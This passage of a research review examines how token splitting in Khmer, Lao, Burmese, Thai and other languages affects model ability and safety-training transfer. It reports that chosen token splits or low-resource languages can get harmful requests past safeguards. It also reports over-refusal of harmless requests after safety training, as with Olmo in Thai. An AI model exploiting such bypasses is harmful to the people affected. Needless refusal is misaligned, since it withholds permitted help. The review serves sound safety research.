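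Missing word spaces don't explain which languages are most sensitive to a new token split. In another test, Ghosh and Jyothi used a model's internal activations to match sentences with their translations. Thai was the most sensitive language, but Chinese and Japanese, which also lack word spaces, were among the less sensitive. The activations came from the last token of each sentence, where researchers also usually measure the harm signal. If a new split changes a Thai sentence's activation so much that it no longer matches its translation, it could also change the harmfulness score, but Ghosh and Jyothi did not measure that.

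They also conclude that languages with heavier splitting are more sensitive to new splits, but their analysis compares questions within each language, and they report results for only four languages. The link was strong in English and Chinese and weak in Basque and Italian. They acknowledge that the study can't separate the effects of vocabulary, amount of text and pretraining.

### Where the tolerance comes from

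Zheng and colleagues traced the tolerance in English to the training that follows pretraining. When they gave pretrained models an instruction split into single characters, the models wrote garbled, misspelled text, though sometimes on the right subject. After supervised fine-tuning, the same models answered fluently. They suggest that a pretrained model treats an odd split as a spelling mistake and imitates it, while a fine-tuned model has learned to answer well however the user writes.

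Models learn to refuse in the same stage of training, which is mostly in English. The tolerance may therefore carry over poorly to other languages, which would help explain the larger losses in the 27-language study. Ghosh and Jyothi did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so this is a guess.

Larger models are somewhat less affected. On the mathematics task, the loss with random splits was 21.1% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 16.2% for the one with 14 billion. Size also helped Llama 3.1 recognise harmful requests in Burmese.

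Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to remove the sensitivity by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on English science questions, with 30 copies of each question split in varied ways. Its average score with random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but its score with normal splits also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%. Most of the random-split gain came from extra training on the questions, since training on 30 copies with the normal split raised that score to 73.7%, although they present the varied splits as an effective remedy.

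### Familiar and unfamiliar splits

These experiments have a weakness as evidence about Khmer. They give a model a split that rarely appeared in its training data, whereas a model that normally receives Khmer as small pieces has been trained on those pieces throughout pretraining. A large loss from a new split shows that the model depends on its usual tokens, but not that small pieces are bad for a model pretrained on them.

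Ghosh and Jyothi's results for Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu show how much familiarity matters. They left these seven South Asian languages out of the main comparison because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Gemma 3's tokenizer uses much larger pieces. The table gives the average science-question score across the seven languages.

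| Split | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.8% | 53.9% |
| Random | 43.5% | 46.3% |
| Single characters | 43.6% | 40.9% |

Gemma scores higher than Qwen with normal splits but lower with single characters. Gemma loses 13 points in the switch, while Qwen, which was trained on smaller pieces, loses about four. A model can evidently learn to work with small pieces to some degree. Gemma's lead with normal splits could come from its tokenizer, its larger size or its training text, and this comparison can't separate these factors.

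The test is also harder to run when a tokenizer already splits text into small pieces, because fewer other splits are possible. On average, a Gujarati sentence can be split in only about 13 ways with Qwen3's tokenizer, compared with roughly 10<sup>60</sup> with Gemma 3's. Mistral's newer tokenizer already breaks Khmer into little more than single bytes, so researchers have almost no other split to compare it with. They would need a model such as Gemma 3, whose tokenizer has larger Khmer pieces to break up.

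### Four tokenizers, one body of text

Training separate models from scratch avoids the problem of familiarity, because each model learns with its own tokens from the start. Lee and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 million sentences, one for each tokenization method they had compared. English made up 89.7% of the sentences, while 558,780 were in Thai, 34,699 in Burmese, 28,295 in Khmer and 9,998 in Lao.

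The methods with the lowest token premiums did not consistently score best. MYTE, which encodes morphemes, had the highest average on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 42.5% against 40.6% for ordinary byte-pair encoding. On a test of cause and effect, ordinary byte-pair encoding scored highest with 61.0%, followed by parity-aware encoding with 58.7% and MYTE with 54.9%. In Thai, too, MYTE was ahead on the first test and ordinary byte-pair encoding on the second.

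The models had to choose the right ending for a short Burmese story from two options. Models using ordinary encoding, parity-aware encoding and MYTE all scored between 48.5% and 50.6%, no better than guessing. With so little Burmese text, a fairer tokenizer was not enough to give the model a usable command of the language, at least at this size.

Translation is the only task with results for all four languages. Before testing, Lee and colleagues trained the models further on millions of translated sentence pairs. The table shows chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the character sequences in a translation match those in a human translation. The first figure is for translation from English and the second is for translation into English.

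| Language | Ordinary byte-pair | Parity-aware byte-pair | MYTE | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 30.8 / 35.4 | 24.2 / 33.4 | 40.4 / 31.1 | 30.5 / 34.1 |
| Burmese | 14.9 / 21.9 | 20.0 / 20.1 | 22.5 / 19.4 | 19.9 / 19.3 |
| Khmer | 15.9 / 24.2 | 17.8 / 20.7 | 26.3 / 20.6 | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| Lao | 13.8 / 24.3 | 19.6 / 22.0 | 25.9 / 20.3 | 20.6 / 18.1 |

Ordinary byte-pair encoding gave the worst translations into Burmese, Khmer and Lao but the best translations from them. A fairer tokenizer seems to help a model write Khmer but not read it. Reading matters more for refusal, because the model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it writes anything. However, scores for all three languages are very low in both directions. But with BLEU, a score based on matching words, ordinary encoding is best for translation into English only from Lao.

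MYTE's good results also took more computation. It split the training text into far more tokens, so its model trained for 300 hours, compared with 68 hours on the same hardware for ordinary encoding. The researchers also compared models that had each trained on 38 billion tokens and reached the same conclusions.

### Repairing the vowel-sign rule

Regmi and colleagues changed only the pre-tokenizer's rule for vowel signs. They trained three small models, each with 268 million parameters, on Nepali and English. They measured prediction in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions. Lower scores are better, and counting bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between tokenizers.

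| Rule | Training tokens | Nepali, bits per byte | English, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 | 1.1706 |
| Repaired | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 | 1.1490 |
| Old | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 | 1.1342 |

The repaired rule lowered the Nepali figure by 4.43% with equal computation. Its tokens are longer, however, so the same number of tokens covers more text. To correct for this, the third model keeps the old rule but reads as much text as the second, which takes 1.59 times the computation.

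Giving the old rule more text removes about 86% of the advantage. The remaining difference is under 1% and could be chance, because Regmi and colleagues trained each model only once. However, they point out that the third model is worse in Nepali despite its extra computation, but better in English, where the repair does not change how text divides into chunks. This makes a small real benefit more likely.

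For Khmer or Lao, the comparison with equal text is more useful, because a developer who has already used all the available Khmer text can't get more of it from a better tokenizer. A better tokenizer would save computation, but on these figures it would improve the model's command of the language only slightly. However, Khmer starts from a worse position with many tokenizers, and Regmi and colleagues did not train a model in any of the four languages.

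*Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* tests the repair on existing models by further training Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B on one gigabyte each of Nepali and English, with three tokenizers. It reports bits per byte on new Nepali text.

| Tokenizer | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before further training | 0.766 | 0.852 |
| Original | 0.471 | 0.501 |
| New merges, old rule | 0.483 | 0.561 |
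| New merges, repaired rule | 0.509 | 0.570 |

The original tokenizer gave the best result in both models, although it needs two to four times as many tokens for Nepali as the repaired one. Part of its lead may come from extra computation, since more tokens also mean more training steps. The repaired version was also trained for as many steps as the version with the old rule and new merges, which required repeating about a third of its text. It then overtook that version on Qwen and halved the gap on Llama, but the original tokenizer still came first.

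An existing model has to learn what 32,000 new tokens mean, and one gigabyte of Nepali contains few examples of each. This probably explains why the repair helped in models trained from scratch but not here. The paper cites work on programming code in which models needed about 50 billion tokens to recover from a change of tokenizer, over a hundred times as many as in this experiment. This fits Sarvam AI's conclusion that an efficient tokenizer must be in place from the start of pretraining.

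The model predicted Nepali less well even though the repair and the new merges also improved the token boundaries. With Llama's original tokenizer, 55% of Nepali tokens start with a vowel sign or another mark that belongs to the letter before it. The changes reduced this to 13%.

### Word borders in Khmer

A Khmer experiment gives the opposite result for a model trained from scratch. In *PrahokBART*, Kaing, Dabre and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a Khmer and English model with 211 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For one version, a word-segmentation program first divided the training text into words, so that no token could cross a word boundary. The other version was trained without this step.

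| Measure | Without word borders | With word borders |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per character | 0.238 | 0.289 |
| English to Khmer, chrF | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| Khmer to English, chrF | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Summaries of Khmer articles, Rouge-L | 18.1 | 26.2 |
| Khmer headlines, Rouge-L | 20.5 | 22.9 |

Rouge-L measures how much of a human-written text reappears, in the same order, in the model's version. Respecting word boundaries raised the token count by about a fifth, yet every score improved. The gain was large for summaries, moderate for headlines and tiny for translation, where the improvement from Khmer to English was not statistically significant. The model could process at most 512 tokens of an article, so the version that respected word boundaries processed slightly less of each long article, but it still wrote better summaries.

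The examples show why fewer tokens can be worse. Without word boundaries, the tokenizer joined មាន ("to have") to ការ, the first syllable of the word for "pressure". It also joined the words for "of" and "mister" because they often occur side by side. The model then has to learn "to have" again for each word that often appears next to it. A tokenizer built only to reduce the number of Khmer tokens could also merge a word that signals harm with its neighbours.

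Kaing and colleagues also varied the amount of training text, which allows a rough comparison of the two causes within one Khmer model. The full collection had 4.2 billion tokens, 0.7 billion of them Khmer, and a smaller one had 401 million tokens in total.

| Task | Loss without word borders | Loss with about a tenth of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer to English, chrF | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Summaries, Rouge-L | 8.2 | 3.4 |
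| Headlines, Rouge-L | 2.4 | 5.6 |

Even within one language, text mattered more for translation and headlines, while word boundaries mattered more for summaries. It is unclear from these results which of these tasks refusal most resembles. The model is also much smaller than a chat model and has no safety training.

### Refusal

These results all concern language ability. Lee and colleagues, Regmi and colleagues, and Kaing and colleagues tested models without safety training, and the two studies of altered splits used ordinary questions rather than harmful requests. A loss of ability doesn't necessarily lead to fewer refusals, since weak understanding can also make a model refuse too often.

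According to Ghosh and Jyothi, Geh and colleagues found that some alternative splits of a harmful English text can get past a model's safety training, even though the text stays the same. This is direct evidence that the tokens alone can affect refusal, as the splitting view requires. But these were unusual splits chosen to have that effect, so they don't show how much the normal split of a Khmer request matters.

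Transliterating a request changes its script and tokens but not its language. Ifebi and colleagues found in their Minionese benchmark that the effect of transliteration on safety depended on the original script. Their 18 languages include Chinese and Japanese but none of the four languages of mainland Southeast Asia.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* comes closest to a test of these explanations. It measures how often a model agrees to fetch a web page for a harmful request. When the researchers rewrote Hindi and Chinese requests in Latin letters, four commercial models agreed more often. This shows that the written form matters apart from the language, but not that the number of tokens matters, because the models were also trained on far less Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, and the paper gives no token counts for the two versions.

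In the same study, ten models fetched a page for an average of 75.2% of harmful requests in Lao, compared with 46.9% in English. The rate was 77.1% in Haitian Creole and 74.5% in Igbo, both of which use Latin letters and word spaces. Lao's script and lack of word spaces therefore don't seem to raise its rate above that of other languages with little available text.

The researchers also found no link between these rates and bytes per character in the seven languages (a correlation of −0.16). This is weaker evidence against the splitting view than it may seem, because a Lao letter always takes three bytes, but the number of tokens it takes varies greatly between tokenizers.

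In a further test, the researchers translated the requests back into English before giving them to the four commercial models. The models received ordinary English tokens, so any remaining difference in behaviour from the original English requests can't come from how the tokenizer splits the other language.

| Original language | Page fetched, request in that language | Page fetched, request translated back |
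|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | 42.7% |
| Chinese | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Hindi | 43.4% | 42.1% |

The rate for the original English requests was 39.1%. About a third of the gap remained after translation in Igbo, and all of it remained in Chinese. Translation evidently changed the wording enough to make some requests look less harmful. The part of the gap that disappeared in Igbo and Swahili could come from the tokens or from the model's weaker command of those languages, because translating a request changes both.

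## Does more safety training help when the tokenizer stays the same?

Safety training in Thai sharply reduces harmful answers in Thai even when the tokenizer stays the same. After one round of this training, three open models gave harmful answers to at most 3.0% of Thai requests, compared with 10.5% to 35.9% before. This is evidence against Shah and colleagues' claim that a poor tokenizer permanently limits how safe a model can be in a language. But tokenizers split Thai much less finely than Khmer or Burmese, and none of the training studies below includes Khmer, Lao or Burmese.

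If a model learns from Thai examples to refuse harmful requests, its tokenizer evidently doesn't prevent it from learning in Thai, but this is little evidence about whether safety training in other languages transfers to Thai. To test transfer, researchers have to leave a language out of the safety training and check whether the model becomes safer in it anyway.

### Safety examples built from templates

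Developers who want refusal examples in Thai can have trouble translating them from another language, because a well-trained model often refuses to translate a harmful request. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids this by removing the harmful words before translation. Google's Gemma 4 replaces them with labelled blanks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checks the template, and Gemma translates the text around the blanks.

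Gemma then fills the blanks directly in Thai. For example, a request to explain how to order an illegal drug online becomes a template with a blank for the drug. Filling it with a drug's name makes the request harmful, while "garden seeds" makes it harmless. Gemma also fills some blanks with local groups, places or events from a profile of the country's culture.

The researchers turned 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million requests in 44 languages, including Thai. They kept a fifth of the English originals, and everything derived from them, for testing. They built a second test in 60 languages from 200 other English requests.

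The researchers first used the training examples for supervised fine-tuning, together with a much larger amount of ordinary instruction data. They then used the examples for preference training on answers sampled from each model. The table shows results for Thai on the 60-language test, in percent, before and after both stages.

| Model | Harmful answers, translated requests | Harmful answers, locally adapted requests | Harmless requests refused |
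|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.5 → 1.1 | 20.0 → 0.0 | 11.7 → 7.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 35.9 → 3.0 | 49.6 → – | 1.7 → 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 → 1.6 | 31.9 → 0.0 | 1.0 → 6.3 |

Olmo's results are the clearest evidence against a permanent cap on how well safety training transfers. Before training, it gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the English requests and 35.9% of the Thai ones. Afterwards, the rates were 0.3% and 3.0%. If the tokenizer set such a cap, most of that gap should have remained.

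Olmo also shows the worst side effect, now refusing about a quarter of harmless Thai requests, while its refusal rate for harmless English requests stayed at about 10%. But indiscriminate refusal doesn't explain most of the drop in harmful Thai answers. If the extra refusals had fallen equally on harmful and harmless requests, the rate of harmful answers would have dropped only to about 27%. Some refusals of requests labeled "harmless" may also be justified, since human raters in 11 languages agreed with only 65% of those labels.

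Apertus, an open Swiss model, improved on both measures in Thai. But all three models got worse at school mathematics in English. Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, Apertus's from 63.3% to 51.4% and Olmo's from 83.0% to 76.2%. The researchers suspect the ordinary instruction data was not good enough.

### Amharic in place of Khmer

Of the 60 languages, Amharic is the most useful substitute for Khmer. It has word spaces, but Llama 3's tokenizer splits it about as finely as Khmer. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B's results in Amharic with those in other languages that were part of the training.

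| Language | Token premium, Llama 3 | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Swahili | about 2.1 | 16.8% | 2.6% |
| Thai | 2.19 | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| Yoruba | about 2.4 | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Hindi | 2.56 | 20.7% | 1.8% |
| Amharic | about 8 | 15.3% | 3.6% |

Amharic has the highest remaining rate in the table, as one would expect if splitting makes safety training somewhat less effective. But its rate is only two points above Thai's, even though Amharic takes nearly four times as many tokens. Llama also ended with slightly higher rates in Estonian (4.3%) and Finnish (4.1%), which use the Latin alphabet.

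The Amharic figures may make Llama look safer than it is. The judge model counted an answer as unsafe only if it complied in a harmful way, so useless answers counted as safe. In the refusal tests by Aziz and colleagues, the same version of Llama refused less than 10% of harmful requests in Amharic. If it behaved similarly here, most of its answers before the training were neither refusals nor harmful. The study doesn't report how often the trained model refuses harmful requests, so the drop in harmful answers from 15.3% to 3.6% doesn't show that it learned to refuse in Amharic.

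Apertus's rate of harmful answers also fell in Amharic, from 31.8% to 1.3%, but Olmo's rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo's Amharic may at first have been too poor to produce a usable harmful answer, and the training may have improved its Amharic without teaching it to refuse. Its refusals of harmless Amharic requests stayed near zero, which fits this explanation. Either the tokenizer's heavy splitting of Amharic text or a shortage of Amharic in the pretraining data could have caused the failure.

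The closest evidence for Khmer and Burmese comes from Aziz and colleagues. Their correction used 32 examples of each kind and made all three of their models more selective in both languages without changing the tokens.

### Editing the weights directly

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses a single calculation instead of training to change a model. The method first identifies "safety neurons", the small share of the model's internal units that respond much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. In many languages with little training text, harmful requests activate different units than they do in English. The method therefore changes the weights leading into the safety neurons so that a harmful request in Thai produces nearly the same activity as its English equivalent.

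The calculation finds the change in weights, Δ*W*, that minimises

$$\lVert X_{\text{harmful}}\,\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{harmless}}\,\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2$$

Here *X* holds the signals that reach the neurons for harmful and harmless requests, and *D* is the gap between activity in English and current activity in the other language. The first term closes that gap, the second keeps harmless requests from changing much, and the third keeps the edit small. The constants γ and λ weight the last two terms.

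Suppose a neuron has one input, with a weight of 1. A harmful Thai request sends it a signal of 2, giving an activity of 2, while the English version gives 5. Raising the weight by 1.5 closes the gap of 3, but it also adds 1.5 to the activity for a harmless request with a signal of 1. A real neuron has thousands of inputs, so the adjustment can mostly change the weights that harmful requests use and harmless ones don't.

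Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 new harmful requests in eight languages. They call the test "zero-shot" because the requests are new, but they used other Thai requests to calculate the edit. The result therefore shows what a developer can do with Thai data, not whether safety transfers to Thai without such data. The table gives the number of unsafe answers before and after the edit.

| Model | Thai | Hebrew | Bengali |
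|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69 → 30 | 109 → 115 | 179 → 144 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22 → 4 | 39 → 46 | 110 → 65 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68 → 18 | 118 → 81 | 182 → 152 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 → 12 | 48 → 24 | 98 → 60 |

The Llama results partly fit the splitting view. Llama 3's tokenizer splits Hebrew more finely than Thai, and the edit improves results in Thai but makes them slightly worse in Hebrew. Results in Bengali, which many tokenizers also split heavily, improve by a smaller proportion than in Thai in all four models.

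Other training can reduce unsafe answers further with the same tokenizer. Liang and colleagues also tried MPO, which trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in English. In Qwen2.5 7B, MPO alone cut the unsafe Bengali answers from 98 to 25, and adding the edit cut them to 11. Most of the unsafe Bengali answers that remained after the edit alone were therefore due to the edit's weakness rather than a limit set by the tokenizer. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, using both methods left the number of unsafe Hebrew answers unchanged at 109.

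The edit hardly changed most models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the edited models refuse harmless requests more often.

### Languages left out of the training

The test in *How I Aligned Your Model* includes 16 languages in which the models received no safety examples. The average rates of harmful answers fell almost as low in these languages as in the others.

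| Model | 43 trained languages besides English | 16 left-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Many of the languages left out of the training have a close relative among the trained ones. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Belarusian is related to Russian and Ukrainian. Lao could likewise benefit from Thai, but Khmer and Burmese have no close relative among the trained languages.

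Georgian is a better guide for those two. It is unrelated to any of the trained languages, has its own alphabet, and uses three bytes per letter, as Khmer does. Llama's rate of harmful answers in Georgian fell from 21.3% to 2.2%, Apertus's from 13.7% to 1.3%, and Olmo's from 6.3% to 1.9%. But Georgian has word spaces, and the study gives no token counts.

Transfer was weakest in Zulu and Hausa. Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Both languages use the Latin alphabet and word spaces, so an unfamiliar script is evidently not the main obstacle to transfer.

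These results probably overstate how well safety would transfer to requests from real users. The test requests have different English originals from the training requests, but the researchers built both sets from templates with the same models. The trained models could therefore have learned to recognise this style of request.

### Transfer from English, Chinese and Korean

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test that limited safety training to English, Chinese and Korean. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment. The table shows the percentage of translated harmful requests that received a harmful answer in three of the languages left out of the safety training.

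| Model and training | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 27 | 65 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 29 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LASA | 0 | 17 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 17 | 52 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 16 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LASA | 4 | 16 | 25 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was enough for Thai but not for Swahili. Token splitting doesn't easily explain this difference, because Llama 3's tokenizer splits the two languages about equally. The Bengali result is even harder to explain this way. Qwen's tokenizer splits Bengali almost into single characters, yet fine-tuning removed more than two thirds of Qwen's harmful answers in Bengali and less than a quarter of those in Swahili.

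The choice of training method doesn't change this pattern. Yang and colleagues tried six existing methods on Qwen, including MPO. After training, Qwen's rate was between 0% and 9% in Thai and between 56% and 79% in Swahili.

LASA builds on the observation that translations of the same request have similar activations in a model's middle layers, whereas in the early and late layers, activations are similar for requests in the same language. Yang and colleagues look for the layer where activations depend most on meaning relative to language, and train a small classifier there to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When the classifier detects harm, the system adds a short instruction to refuse in the user's language. The researchers fine-tune the model further to follow these instructions.

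On Llama, moving the classifier from the chosen layer to the last layer raised the average rate of harmful answers over ten languages from 2.8% to 8.0%. The rate was 4.4% with the best ordinary training method.

Yang and colleagues also measured how the classifier's accuracy depends on the model's general knowledge in the same language. For Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the results in Swahili followed the curve

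$$A_{\text{safety}} = c\,\bigl(1 - a\,e^{-b\,A_{\text{knowledge}}}\bigr)$$

where *A* stands for accuracy and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants chosen to fit the data. As a model's Swahili improves, it recognises harm better, first quickly and then more slowly. Larger models can therefore recognise more harm in what are usually the same tokens. The fit is very close (an R² of 0.988), but that is easy to achieve with three adjustable constants and only a handful of models.

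The Swahili figures are less certain than the Thai ones. In a check of 200 answers across ten languages, the judge model, GPT-4o, agreed with people on every Thai answer but on only 80% of the Swahili ones. Yang and colleagues also do not report testing for refusals of harmless requests, which a classifier trained on English, Chinese and Korean could wrongly flag in a language the model knows poorly.

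### Shared safety pathways

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) look for connections between safety neurons instead of treating each neuron separately. They link two neurons in neighbouring layers if both tend to be active on harmful requests, or if changing one clearly changes the other. The links form what they call a safety pathway, and each language's pathway partly overlaps with the English one.

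To test whether the connections shared between refusals in English and other languages matter, the researchers replaced their activity with the average activity on harmless requests. On one test, Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful answers in languages other than English rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. The same change to an equal number of random connections had almost no effect. The model's refusals in other languages therefore depend heavily on connections that it also uses to refuse in English.

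The training method updates only the weights in the English pathway, which make up less than 1% of the model. It uses harmful requests and refusals in several languages. Thai appears only in averages, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't appear at all.

Miao and colleagues also left one language at a time out of the training of Gemma 2 9B. On a set of harmful requests called MultiJail, the rate of harmful answers in the left-out language fell as follows:

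| Left-out language | Before training | After training in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Korean | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Nepali | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Hungarian | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Afrikaans | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safety transferred to all five languages, though less fully to Bengali. Gemma is a lenient test of whether splitting words into small pieces weakens transfer, because Gemma 3's tokenizer cuts Bengali and Nepali into much larger pieces than Qwen3's does, and Gemma 2's may well do the same.

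Training only in English is a stricter test of transfer. It lowered Gemma's average on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding the other languages lowered it further to 2.3%. Qwen3 8B ended at 23.4% after English-only training, but Miao and colleagues give two starting averages for it, 15.2% and 28.1%, apparently over different sets of languages. It is therefore unclear whether the training made Qwen safer or less safe.

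The full method had mixed effects on how often models refused harmless English requests that sound harmful. Gemma's refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% and Llama's from 6.4% to 4.0%, but Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 5.6%. In other languages, Miao and colleagues measured refusals only on exam questions, and the rate stayed below 1%. Exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so this test wouldn't detect the kind of excessive refusal that Olmo developed in Thai.

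### Costs that remain

Even where safety training succeeded with an unchanged tokenizer, heavy splitting may have made it less effective. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give the same safety training to two versions of a model that differ only in their tokenizers, and none of these studies did so. A model whose tokenizer splits Khmer into larger pieces might need fewer safety examples, or refuse fewer harmless requests after the same training.

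Developers usually limit the length of each training example in tokens, so languages that need more tokens fit less content into each example. Miao and colleagues set the limit at 512 tokens. With Llama 3's tokenizer, 512 tokens of Thai hold about as much content as 234 tokens of English. The equivalent is only 60 English tokens for Khmer and 44 for Burmese. A request and a short refusal might just fit, but the limit would cut off most useful answers to harmless requests, and models need those answers to learn when not to refuse.
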